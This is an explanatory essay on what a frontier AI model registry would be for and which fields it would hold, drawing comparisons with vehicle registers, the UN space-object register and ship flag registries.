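# The Purpose of a Frontier AI Registry and the Data It Must Hold

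## What a registry is and the three purposes it can serve

A registry is an official record of things or persons that the law requires someone to report to a public authority. Each registered thing has an entry, each item of data in the entry is a field, and the registrant is the person, company or state that must file the entry and keep it correct. Governments keep registries of companies, land, medicines, chemicals and nuclear material. A frontier AI registry applies the same device to the most capable general-purpose AI models, or to the companies that build them. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose a central government database to which developers would report such models before releasing them to the public. (Engineers also use "model registry" for a developer's private store of trained models, which Convergence Analysis (2024), a research group,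 rightly treats as a separate subject.)

For example, the number on a British car's plate identifies its entry in the vehicle register of the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). According to DVLA (2022), the entry holds that number, the vehicle identification number, the make and model, emissions and tax status, and the name and address of the "registered keeper". Anyone can enter a plate number into the public web service *Get vehicle information from DVLA* to see the car's year of manufacture, engine size and tax status, but a private person must show "reasonable cause" and pay £2.50 to get the keeper's name. *Request information about a vehicle or its registered keeper from DVLA* gives finding out who was responsible for an accident as an example of reasonable cause.

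### Licences, transparency reports and incident databases

A driving licence is different from a registration, and DVLA keeps a separate register of drivers with their entitlements, convictions and relevant medical history. An authority issuing licences decides who may do something and can later withdraw that permission. A registry can work without any such judgement. McKernon and colleagues want an AI registry to work this way because tests of model safety are too immature for a regulator to know what developers should have to pass. Registration does become a weak form of permission where the law forbids anyone to operate without an entry, but anyone who files the form and pays the fee can get it.

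A transparency report differs from a registry entry in that the developer holds it. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a frontier developer to publish on its own website each new frontier model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Much of this could go in a registry entry, but the developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets or security. Anyone who wants to count the frontier models in existence also has to work out who the developers are and then visit each one's website.

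Incident databases record events. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to name the model, although the reporter would presumably do so in the description. McKernon and colleagues suggest linking an incident database to a registry so that officials can match each incident to a registered model, which only works if both use the same identifier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes all three instruments: a public transparency report, an incident report within 72 hours, and a disclosure statement that large developers file with a state office, which is the only one of the three that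 creates a registry.

### Three questions for an entry

People consult registries for different reasons, and most disagreement about what an AI registry should contain arises because designers have different reasons in mind.

One purpose of a registry is identification, which means establishing what a thing is. For this, a reader needs a unique identifier, meaning a number or code that stays with one thing when its name or owner changes, and enough description to tell that thing from similar ones. People's names hardly matter. DVLA supplies vehicle numbers, makes and models in bulk, without keeper details, to firms that check whether a second-hand car is stolen, cloned or an insurance write-off. A regulator could similarly use an AI registry to find out which models exist and which of them a given rule covers. This is part of what Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *AI Model Registries*, calls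 legibility.

*Who needs to know about it?* Notification has two audiences. Other states want to know about things that could affect their territory or their own records. DVLA, for example, shares vehicle data so that foreign authorities can check a car presented for registration there. Private parties want to know what they are dealing with. According to UNCITRAL (2019), the United Nations body for trade law, a well-kept business registry lets the public look up potential partners and clients, at home and abroad, which lowers the risk of contracting with them. Private demand can be large. A minister's answer in Hansard (2003), the record of the British Parliament, reported 937,125 disclosures of vehicle keepers' details for reasonable cause in 2001–02, with most requests coming from insurers and finance houses. A government might show a buyer of AI services a field that it would never send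 to a rival state, or the reverse, so choosing notification as a purpose does not settle who should receive which data.

A registry can help establish whose law applies and who answers for harm. To do this, it must identify a person and a place. McKernon and colleagues give company registration as the basic case, in which a company must name an agent to accept the legal papers that begin a lawsuit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) extends the idea to AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with tools on someone's behalf. Someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know who is responsible, what authority the agent acted under and what it did, and the paper argues that these facts are "not dynamically available" without registration. The qualifier "dynamically" matters because an investigator with legal powers can often trace the operator through server logs or payment records. A registry lowers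 the cost of finding out, so more people can do it. For example, with a plate number, a form and £2.50, the owner of a dented car can trace the other vehicle, which would otherwise take a police inquiry.

Identifying the registered party doesn't settle who is liable. DVLA describes a vehicle's keeper as a first point of contact for establishing where liability may lie, since the keeper may not have been driving. An AI registry would have the same limitation for an agent that one company runs for a customer on another company's model.

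### What gets an entry

A law on frontier AI could attach the entry to any of several layers:

- the developer, the company that trains models;
- the model, in practice a large set of numbers ("weights") that training adjusts and that turn inputs into outputs;
- a version of the model, for example after further training;
- a deployed product, such as a chatbot, which adds an interface, tools and filters to a model;
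- an agent, acting for a particular person or organisation;
- a computing cluster, the linked machines on which training takes place.

The choice matters more because models, unlike cars, are not single objects in a single place. McKernon and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication, with sizes spanning three orders of magnitude, and that only some of them were ever released to the public. At least fifty models now fit under the name. A registry of "models" might therefore have one entry for GPT-3, or eight, or fifty, and a single entry could cover systems with very different abilities. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a family of models, described by its most capable members. They borrow this approach from the US Food and Drug Administration, which accepts one registration for medicines that differ only in dose.

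European regulators draw the boundary differently. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider does to it afterwards counts as part of the same model. Under the indicative test reported in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a second company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than that, so a great many altered versions can circulate without adding a provider to the list of those responsible.

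Copies are a harder problem than versions because a developer can run identical weights on thousands of machines in several countries at once, and so can anyone else if the weights are published. Like the "make and model" field in the vehicle register, an entry for the model narrows down the design but doesn't identify the copy involved in an incident. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know what exists, but a claimant needs to know who was running the model, and the entry names only who trained it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that different firms often build the layers of an agent, with one adding tools or memory to another's model. It warns that a vague boundary between model and system puts duties on the wrong firm, duplicates them, or leaves gaps in enforcement.

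### Training compute as the entry test

Lawmakers also have to say which models are big enough to count. Most have settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large language models of the standard design a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model forwards takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how each parameter should change takes about four. The Commission states the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those the formula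 should use the number of active parameters.

Take a model with 1 trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and this model, at 1.2 × 10^26, is at twelve times that threshold. It exceeds the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use to define a frontier model by only a fifth. The Commission accepts estimates that a provider believes are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would put the true figure between 0.84 and 1.56 × 10^26. The model would still be above the EU threshold, but the error could decide whether California's law applies. The two states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a calculation from the original training run alone gives a minimum.

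The choice of threshold also affects how many models the registry would hold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and adds that far fewer exceed 10^26.

Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed in actual use. With 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at half that rate, the example model takes about 56 days to train. An authority could check a developer's figure this way if it knew about the cluster, which would require a low enough reporting threshold for clusters. According to Convergence Analysis, President Biden's 2023 executive order set that threshold at 10^20 operations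 per second. Those 50,000 chips reach about half of that at their peak, so in eight weeks a cluster too small to be reported could have trained a model large enough to fall under the order's reporting rule for models.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A developer can also use distillation to transfer ability from a large model to a small one, and the Commission's guidelines do not require counting the large model's compute toward the small model's total.

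### Recording a fact and creating a status

A registry entry can either record an existing fact or create a new one. In land law, an entry that creates a right is called "constitutive". ELRA, which represents Europe's land registries, gives Croatia as an example in *Legal effects of Registration*, because a buyer there who has signed a contract does not own the land until ownership is registered. ELRA also describes a "declarative" system, in which the entry serves as evidence of the right.

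The British vehicle register mainly serves to record. It lists keepers, not owners, and *What is a V5C* from Auto Express notes that the registration certificate carries a warning on its front that it is not proof of ownership. But a different statute can later give such a record new legal consequences. Before October 2012, a landowner in England or Wales could get a keeper's name from DVLA after a parking dispute, but the keeper had no duty to say who had been driving or to accept the charge. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 then let landowners pursue the keeper, subject to conditions such as prompt notice, although the register still held the same sort of name as before. McKernon and colleagues insist that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation. They may well mean it, but a developer who knows the parking example has some reason to consider how a later legislature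 could use each field.

The legal effect of an entry is separate from how closely the registrar checks the filing. Under the United Nations' *Registration of a business* (2019), a state can choose between a registry that only records what a business submits and one that verifies the filing and decides whether the business qualifies. In either kind, an entry could serve only as evidence, or it could be required before the registrant may trade.

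Four questions, then, are enough to describe a registry of AI models or of anything else:

1. What must the registrant register, and when? An EU notification can fall due before training has finished, while McKernon and colleagues would wait until just before public release.
2. Which fields must the entry contain?
3. What legal effect does the entry have, whether under the registry's own law or under another that relies on it?
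4. Who may read each field, and on what grounds?

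## The United Nations register of space objects

The United Nations has kept a public register of satellites and other spacecraft since 1962. Governments at first contributed voluntarily, under a 1961 General Assembly resolution. The *Convention on Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* came into force in 1976 and made registration compulsory for the states that joined it. Other states can still contribute voluntarily. *Critical issues related to registration of space objects and transparency* (Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell, 2018) describes the treaty's main purpose as transparency, based on a belief that compulsory registration would help to identify objects in space. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) runs the register. Its *Toolkit on Good Registration Practices for Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2025) also lists attributing liability and avoiding collisions among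 the objectives, so the same short entry is meant to serve several purposes.

### The Convention, article by article

The registrant is a state, even when a private company owns the satellite. Article I defines a "launching State" as a state that launches the object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility it is launched from. Several states can easily qualify for one satellite.

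Article II requires a launching state to keep a national registry and to enter in it each object sent into orbit or beyond. Each state decides what else its registry contains. If an object has several launching states, they must agree on which of them will register it, and that state becomes the "State of registry". This rule prevents double entries but makes omissions easy. UNOOSA questioned 46 states and the European Space Agency for *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), and some governments said they had not registered a satellite because they expected another state to do it. *Complications*, a web page on disputed cases, describes several satellites of the operators NSS and Inmarsat that the Netherlands and Britain declined to register. France, which registers the launches of the Ariane rockets that carried them, did not register the satellites either.

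Under Article III, the UN Secretary-General keeps the central register, with "full and open access" for everyone. A hostile military can read the same fields as an ally or an insurer, which probably helps explain why Article IV requires so little information. The United Nations' *Information furnished in conformity with the Convention on Registration of Objects Launched* (2025) reproduces the American filing for May and June 2025. The entry for one satellite in that filing, Hawk-12A, shows what information the register provides.

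| Field required by Article IV | Entry for Hawk-12A | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Name of launching state or states | No separate column; the United States made the filing | Jurisdiction and liability |
| Designator or registration number | 2025-138C | Identification |
| Date and territory or location of launch | 26 June 2025, Rocket Lab Launch Complex, New Zealand | Identification; also liability, since the territory makes New Zealand a launching state |
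| Nodal period (time taken by one orbit) | 95.08 minutes | Identification |
| Inclination (tilt of the orbit to the equator) | 97.44 degrees | Identification |
| Apogee (highest altitude) | 532 km | Identification |
| Perigee (lowest altitude) | 512 km | Identification |
| General function | "C", practical applications such as weather or communications | Notification |

The four orbital figures also give other operators a rough idea of where a satellite flies. They don't reliably identify it, because they describe the size, shape and tilt of its orbit but not its position along that orbit. Of the 27 Starlink satellites launched together on 25 June 2025, 25 have identical values in all four fields, so only the designator distinguishes them. The figures also go out of date, because Article IV doesn't require a state to correct them when a satellite moves. The only compulsory update is a notice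 that an object has left Earth orbit, which states must give only "to the greatest extent feasible".

Article V requires a state that has marked an object with its designator or registration number to tell the Secretary-General, but nothing obliges the state to mark it. The drafters evidently did not expect the register entry to be enough, because Article VI requires other states to help as far as feasible, particularly those with tracking facilities, when a state still can't identify an object that has damaged it or may be hazardous. The state asking for help supplies what it knows about the time, nature and circumstances of the event.

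The General Assembly later recommended further fields in its resolution 62/101. The UN General Assembly's *Recommendations on enhancing the practice of States and international intergovernmental organizations* (2008) first tries to make the existing data comparable, with the standard international designator, launch times in Coordinated Universal Time, uniform units and a fuller description of function. It then suggests adding:

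- the position of a geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator;
- any change in operating status, such as a satellite ceasing to work;
- the approximate date of re-entry;
- the date and physical conditions of a move to a disposal orbit;
- web links to official information.

When supervision of a satellite changes while it is in orbit, the state of registry could also report the date, the new owner or operator, and any change of position or function. Most of these fields are for notification, but the owner or operator also matters for liability, and Article IV does not require states to report it. Nearly two-thirds of the registering participants in UNOOSA's 2023 study had voluntarily identified the owner or operator in their latest filing.

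### Jurisdiction and liability

Two other treaties determine the legal effect of an entry. Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gives jurisdiction and control over an object to the state that registers it. Tăiatu and Hobe write in *Registration of Space Objects* that a state must register an object if it wants to retain jurisdiction and control over it. No state owns orbit, so without this rule it would be unclear whose law applied on board.

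Liability comes from the Liability Convention of 1972, whose Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the surface of the Earth. "Absolutely" means that the victim need not prove fault. The rule does not mention registration. Put together, the treaties work like this:

1. The facts of a launch make one or more states launching states, and each is exposed to liability from then on.
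2. Those states choose one of their number to register the object, and the entry gives that state jurisdiction and control.
3. By naming the launching states and the place of launch, the entry helps a victim find out whom to pursue.

A state can't escape liability by leaving a satellite off the register or deleting it later, and an entry doesn't prove that the registering state is liable. In the 2025 filing, the United States declares that it is "not necessarily a launching State" for everything it registers, and explains that it files to make the treaties more effective in practice. This is hard to reconcile with the Convention, which defines a state of registry as a launching state, but it puts more satellites on the register.

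The word "procures" is a weak point because the Convention refers to a state that procures a launch, and today the buyer is often a company. Some governments told UNOOSA that their national laws count launches their companies carry out abroad, while others use the treaty's wording as it stands. A victim may therefore know which company ordered a launch and still face an argument over whether that company's government is a launching state.

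### Cosmos 954

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, on 18 September 1977. Its notice to the United Nations, UNOOSA's *Information Furnished in Conformity with General Assembly Resolution 1721 B (XVI)* (1977), is dated 1 November. The Soviet Union submitted it under the old voluntary resolution, not the Convention. On 24 January 1978 the satellite broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim, reprinted by the Japanese space agency JAXA in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes what happened next.

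The register played almost no part in identifying the wreck. The American government offered help within minutes of the re-entry, and later that day the Soviet ambassador in Ottawa confirmed that his government had expected the satellite to come down. Search teams found fragments, one with Cyrillic lettering. A Soviet delegate acknowledged the debris at a UN meeting on 14 February, and the embassy did so in writing on 31 May. Canada relied on the search and these admissions to show where the debris came from, and cited the UN notice only as part of the history of the launch.

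Moscow gave Canada no warning. On the day of the crash, the Soviet ambassador told Canadian officials that parts might have fallen near the Aleutian Islands, that there should be no sizeable hazard, and that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. But all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some lethally so. Canada asked urgent questions about the satellite on 24 January and repeated them several times up to April. The Soviet embassy answered some on 21 March and more on 31 May, four months after the crash.

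The search and clean-up ran until October 1978 and cost Canada C$13.97 million, of which it claimed C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, an analysis in the *McGill Law Journal*, Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. Canada relied mainly on absolute liability under the 1972 convention and argued that radioactive debris making land unfit for use was "damage to property". In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and just over a fifth of the cost, without expressly accepting legal liability.

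Nobody disputed which state had launched Cosmos 954, so a better entry would not have changed the claim much. It might have changed the search, had it mentioned the reactor, but a complete Article IV entry would have given Canada an orbit and a general function. The gap has not really closed. In UNOOSA's 2023 study, one participant reported that its form for UN filings includes whether a satellite carries a nuclear power source. (Governments can also send notices under a separate set of UN principles on nuclear power in space, adopted in 1992.)

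### How well the register works now

Most satellites are registered. McDowell, in *Registration of Satellites with the United Nations*, counted 7,106 registered payloads out of 7,575 launched by the end of 2016, or 93.8%. Recent figures are lower and vary by source. UNOOSA's 2025 toolkit presentation gives 19,928 of roughly 21,750 functional objects, or about 91.5%. The office's web page, *United Nations Register of Objects Launched into Outer Space*, gave about 88% in July 2025 and about 85% by February 2026. The presentation and the web page may be counting different things, but that is less likely to explain the fall between the web page's two figures.

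Much of the shortfall in registrations is probably due to delay. A post about UNOOSA's annual report, copied on gondola.cc, gives a record 2,636 registrations in 2025. Ex Terra's *Record Launches and Broadband Growth Propel Global Space Economy to $429 Billion* (2026) reports an industry count of 4,434 satellites launched that year, about 1,800 more than were registered. Some of the registrations must have been for earlier launches, so the two numbers can't be used to calculate a registration rate for 2025.

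The Convention's only deadline is "as soon as practicable", which governments interpret as anything from days to years. The United States sent its data for May and June 2025 on 29 September. UNOOSA entered the data on 3 October, the UN document is dated 23 December, and in February 2026 the office still listed the filing as being processed. Five filings that it was processing in July 2025, from Pakistan, Germany, Japan, China and Italy, were also still on the list in February. Readers could not search the register at that time because changes to UNOOSA's website had taken the online index out of service.

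The same American filing lists for the first time three satellites launched on 1 November 2022, nearly three years earlier. They appear as USA 546, 547 and 548, names from the series that the United States uses for its military satellites. Their function is given as "C", the same letter that covers Starlink's internet satellites. Other governments write phrases such as "Satellite conducting missions assigned by the Government". Such entries arguably satisfy the duty to state a "general function", but a rival state learns almost nothing from them. Some governments told UNOOSA that others regard military satellites as "deniable" and exempt from registration, although the Convention makes no such exception.

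Entries also become outdated. Parties to the Convention must notify the UN when an object leaves orbit, but fewer than a third of those in the 2023 study do so or plan to, although some had not yet had a satellite come down. The American filing does list dozens of objects that have left orbit, with their dates.

Sales of satellites in orbit cause a deeper problem. When a company in one country sells a working satellite to a company in a country that had no part in the launch, the buyer's state now supervises the operator but, not being a launching state, can't become the state of registry. The seller's state remains liable for a satellite that it no longer controls. Governments have improvised. Some delete the entry after a sale, and one of these first asks the buyer for a letter promising that its own state will register the satellite. Others refuse to register anything they did not help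 to launch. One government told UNOOSA that a transfer had taken it by surprise. In the United Nations' *Outer Space*, a transcript of a 2026 meeting of the UN's space law subcommittee, Luxembourg reports a recent agreement with Britain defining the two states' responsibilities in a satellite transfer, an approach that can settle responsibilities one sale at a time.

### What would count as launching an AI model

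The Convention has nothing to do with AI, but its definition of a launching state is a tempting model for any treaty that wants to attach AI systems to governments. Training is the nearest thing to a launch, since it happens over a definite period on particular machines. The four kinds of launching state would then become:

- the state whose company trains the model (launches);
- the state that commissions the training, or whose company does (procures);
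- the state where the data centre stands (territory);
- the state whose company owns the data centre (facility).

A French company could train a model for the Emirati government in a Norwegian data centre with an American owner, and all four states would qualify. This would help a victim, because at least one of the four is likely to be solvent and willing to negotiate. Norway might object, because it would remain liable after training ended, when it no longer had any connection with the model. States with launch sites already face this problem, and several of them told UNOOSA that they want another state to commit to registering a foreign satellite before they allow its launch. States with data centres would presumably ask for the same commitment for foreign models.

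The analogy fails badly on copying, because no one can copy a satellite the way anyone can copy published weights. A launch puts a countable number of objects into space, and the Convention treats pieces that break off as part of the original object, so the state that launched Cosmos 954 could be liable for the fragments that reached the ground. If the states behind a model's original training remain liable, they answer for versions that strangers have altered. Space law accepts something like this when a satellite is sold in orbit, but those sales are few and the satellite remains one object. If each new deployment counts as a launch instead, liability falls closer to the person who caused the harm, but the registry has to track a very large number of operators, some of whom will not want to be found.

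A designator wouldn't settle the matter either. A registry could record a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code computed from the whole file, and any exact copy would produce the same code. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different code, and someone harmed by a model normally sees only what it wrote or did, which isn't enough to compute the hash.

The other difficulty is location. Article VIII supplies jurisdiction where no state has any, much as a flag does for a ship on the high seas. But a running copy of a model always sits on hardware in some state's territory. Its user may be in a second state and its developer in a third, and each state can plausibly apply its own law. An AI registry that gave jurisdiction to one of them would take it from the others, and it would be far harder to get governments to sign such an agreement.

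Space objects are also visible. The US Space Force tracks them and publishes the data, which UNOOSA uses to list objects that no state has registered. The office can give a figure of 85% only because it has this data. There is no comparable way to observe every large training run from outside, and Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP covers only those that developers have disclosed. The operator of an AI registry therefore could not tell how many models were missing from it. An AI version of Article VI would have the same problem, because the article relies on states that own radars and telescopes. For a model, the nearest equivalent is the logs of cloud companies and developers, so a state asking for help would need other governments to have the legal power to get those logs and be willing to share them.

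## Ship registries and the choice of flag

Registration gives a ship a nationality, which determines whose law applies on board on the high seas, where no state is sovereign. A shipowner can register with any country willing to accept the ship. Space law works in a similar way, but only a state that took part in a satellite's launch can become its state of registry. Shipping is therefore the clearest example of what happens when registration creates jurisdiction and the registrant chooses the registry.

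### What a flag does

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) of 1982 contains the main rules. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships and letting them fly its flag, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. The article requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state but does not define the term. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, with a few exceptions such as piracy. A ship that sails under two flags and uses whichever is convenient may be treated as having no nationality.

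Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over "administrative, technical and social matters" on board. Its duties include keeping a register of its ships' names and particulars, surveying each ship before registration, applying the generally accepted safety rules and investigating serious accidents.

Suppose a Greek company's tanker flies the Liberian flag and meets a French warship in mid-Atlantic. The French captain may suspect that the tanker's insurance is worthless, but can't board it to check, because that authority belongs to Liberia. If the tanker later calls at Marseille, French inspectors can go aboard and detain it if it is unsafe. This power over foreign ships in port is called port state control.

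### The fields, and the number on the hull

No binding international rules govern how a state registers a ship, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Fields therefore vary between countries. IMO's *Guidelines on the Registration of Ships* (2026) indicate the usual ones by listing what a registrar should check: current and former names, builder, year of build, type, tonnage, main dimensions, identification number and owners. Registers commonly record mortgages too, and a registrar may ask for a certificate from the previous registry showing that the ship has none.

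The Continuous Synopsis Record is more uniform, because the international convention on safety at sea, SOLAS, prescribes its contents. It follows a ship from one register to the next. The British government's *Continuous synopsis record (CSR) forms and guidance* (2014) applies it to passenger ships, and to cargo ships of at least 500 gross tons, on international voyages. The form itself, Panama Ship Registry's *Continuous Synopsis Record (CSR)* (2026), and the summary in Knowledge of Sea's *Continuous Synopsis Record (CSR)* give these fields:

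- the flag state, the date of registration there and the port of registration;
- the ship's name and IMO number;
- the registered owner's name, address and identification number;
- the name and address of any bareboat charterer, who leases the ship and takes complete control of it;
- the name, addresses and identification number of the company that manages the ship's safety;
- the classification societies (private bodies that inspect ships) with which the ship is classed;
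- the bodies that issued its safety and security certificates;
- the date on which its registration with that state ended.

Each change adds to the record without erasing earlier entries. The crew must keep the whole record on board, open to inspection, even after a sale or a change of flag. A port inspector can therefore read a ship's history without writing to its former registries.

The IMO number ties this history to one hull. A central scheme assigns it, the ship keeps it for life, and SOLAS requires the owner to mark it permanently on the ship. If a new owner renames a tanker and moves it from Panama's register to Gabon's, the ship's name, port of registry and registered owner all change, but its IMO number stays the same. Owners and managing companies also have numbers, so an investigator can look for other ships with the same owner or manager. For smaller ships without an IMO number,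 IMO suggests using a call sign or an official registration number.

The synopsis record has no field for the beneficial owner, the person or entity that ultimately owns or profits from the ship. The registered owner is often a company that exists only to hold one ship, so an accident victim may not be able to identify the beneficial owner even from a complete and accurate record.

### Open registries and their defence

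A "closed" registry takes only ships with some tie to the country, usually through their owners or crew. An "open" registry also takes foreign-owned ships, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025), in *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*, describes how Panama, Liberia and Honduras attracted shipowners after the Second World War with lower taxes and lighter regulation, and how trade unions objected that safety and working conditions would suffer.

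Shipowners register much of the world's fleet under foreign flags. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, lists 447 million deadweight tons of carrying capacity under Liberia's flag at the start of 2026, 350 million under Panama's and 318 million under the Marshall Islands'. These three small countries together held about 45% of the world total of 2.5 billion. The largest owners were in Greece (397 million), China (377 million) and Japan (243 million). Only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, published by the German shipping institute ISL. ISL puts the ten largest open registries at 55% of world tonnage, while Cavalcanti de Mello Filho cites UNCTAD for a share above 70%. The figures probably differ because ISL and UNCTAD count different registries as open.

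Open registries can be defended on their record. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports an assessment of flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaty ratifications. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, as did China, Greece and Japan. The International Chamber of Shipping, which publishes the table, represents shipowners and has an interest in the result, but government inspectors supply the port data.

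Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains that a small state can manage a huge fleet by opening offices in a few shipping hubs, relying on reputable classification societies, cooperating with other states and removing bad ships from the register. LISCR, the company that operates Liberia's registry, has an office in Dulles, Virginia. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes the growth of the leading registries to compliance, predictable prices and good inspection records. This makes commercial sense because port inspectors look more closely at ships whose flag has a bad record, and a ship earns no money while it is detained.

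### The genuine link in court

The leading case on the genuine link is *M/V Saiga (No. 2)*, which Saint Vincent and the Grenadines took to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The *Saiga*, a tanker flying that country's flag, sold fuel to fishing vessels off Guinea on 27 October 1997. Officers on a Guinean patrol boat arrested the ship the next day beyond the southern limit of Guinea's exclusive economic zone. They fired live ammunition and severely injured two people. Guinea then unloaded the cargo, and its courts convicted the master of smuggling and tax evasion.

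ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999) recounts that Guinea first argued that the ship had no valid registration. Its provisional certificate had expired on 12 September 1997, and it was arrested before the date of its permanent one, 28 November. The tribunal treated nationality as a question of fact. It considered Saint Vincent's shipping law, the signs of nationality on board and the country's consistent conduct as flag state. It also noted that Guinea had raised no doubts until October 1998. The tribunal rejected the objection, so a ship does not necessarily lose its nationality when its certificate lapses.

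Guinea also argued that it need not recognise the ship's nationality, because no genuine link existed. The tribunal held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that it does not give other states criteria for challenging a registration. In any case, it found Guinea's evidence too weak to show that the link was missing. It ruled the arrest unlawful.

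After this judgment, a state that suspects a flag state of neglect can report the matter to that same flag state and do little else on the high seas. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the exclusive jurisdiction that normally comes with it. On this view, states could accept that a ship is Gabonese and still refuse to defer to Gabon if Gabon is plainly unwilling to control it. The article uses the term "flags of deceit", taken from the shipping journal *Lloyd's List*, for registries that knowingly serve the shadow fleet, the ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and Venezuela. The argument is attractive, but it is a proposed reading of the law, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho concedes that unwillingness may be hard to prove.

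### The treaty that never came into force

Governments tried to make the genuine link more specific in the United Nations Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships (1986). A flag state would have to require either some national participation in the ownership of its ships or a "satisfactory part" of the crew drawn from its nationals and residents. The shipowning company would need to be established in the flag state or have a representative there to receive legal papers. People with a legitimate interest would be able to find out who was accountable for a ship.

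The convention needs 40 states with at least 25% of world tonnage to enter into force. IMO lists fifteen as of March 2020, and TradeWinds reported the same number when Britain called for the convention's revival. Registration practice already differed so much in the 1950s that the UN's legal drafters left "genuine link" undefined, and open registries have since become an important part of the industry. Not all open registries opposed the convention, since Liberia is one of the fifteen. The text may also have been too weak to win over stricter states, because it lets each government decide how much national ownership is enough.

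### False flags

A flag of convenience is a real registration, whereas a ship flies a false flag when the flag's state never registered it or has ended its registration. IMO describes operators who keep flying a flag after their registration ends, set up fake registries with convincing websites, or broadcast another ship's identity over the ship tracking system. The Democratic Republic of the Congo brought the problem to IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently.

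The number of falsely flagged ships has grown quickly. TradeWinds reported more than 100 in about 2023. The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes major reform of ship registration process* reports 529 between April 2025 and April 2026, affecting nearly 40 states. No classification society had classed 356 of them, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* cites the data firm Windward, which found 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags in the first quarter of 2026, only slightly more than the 285 in the previous quarter. Windward linked 88% of these tankers to Western sanctions and identified 20 fraudulent registries. It put the shadow fleet at more than 2,100 vessels, which suggests that most of those ships can still find a real registry to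 take them.

Shipowners have good reason to want a valid registration. A falsely flagged ship is stateless, and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho notes that any state may enforce its laws against it. IMO's database marks such a ship "false flag" until it registers somewhere. Even a valid entry in a negligent registry still gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over the ship on the high seas, which keeps foreign patrols away.

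IMO's voluntary 2026 guidelines recommend that, before permanently registering a ship, registrars verify its IMO number, check its ownership and obtain proof that the previous registry has deleted it. They also encourage registries to offer a public online tool for checking certificates, and to exchange information about deleted ships so that owners can't escape enforcement by "flag hopping". LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* records that governments did not fully agree on some points, including references to national sanctions.

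### Choosing a state for an AI model

If governments agreed that the law of the state of registration would govern an AI model everywhere, a Californian developer facing strict testing rules could register its model in a country that charged a fee and tested nothing. Its staff, chips and customers would stay where they were. Changing registry would be easier for the developer than for a shipowner, because there would be no physical ship to survey. A registry state considering tighter rules would know that its clients could leave within days, perhaps taking much of its revenue with them.

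The defence of open registries applies in part to AI. A small state could hire competent outside evaluators, as Liberia uses classification societies, and a developer might pay for a registration that customers trusted. But good flags prosper partly because foreign ports inspect ships and detain substandard ones. An AI registry would need a similar check, so the states where people use a model must keep the power to examine it and block it.

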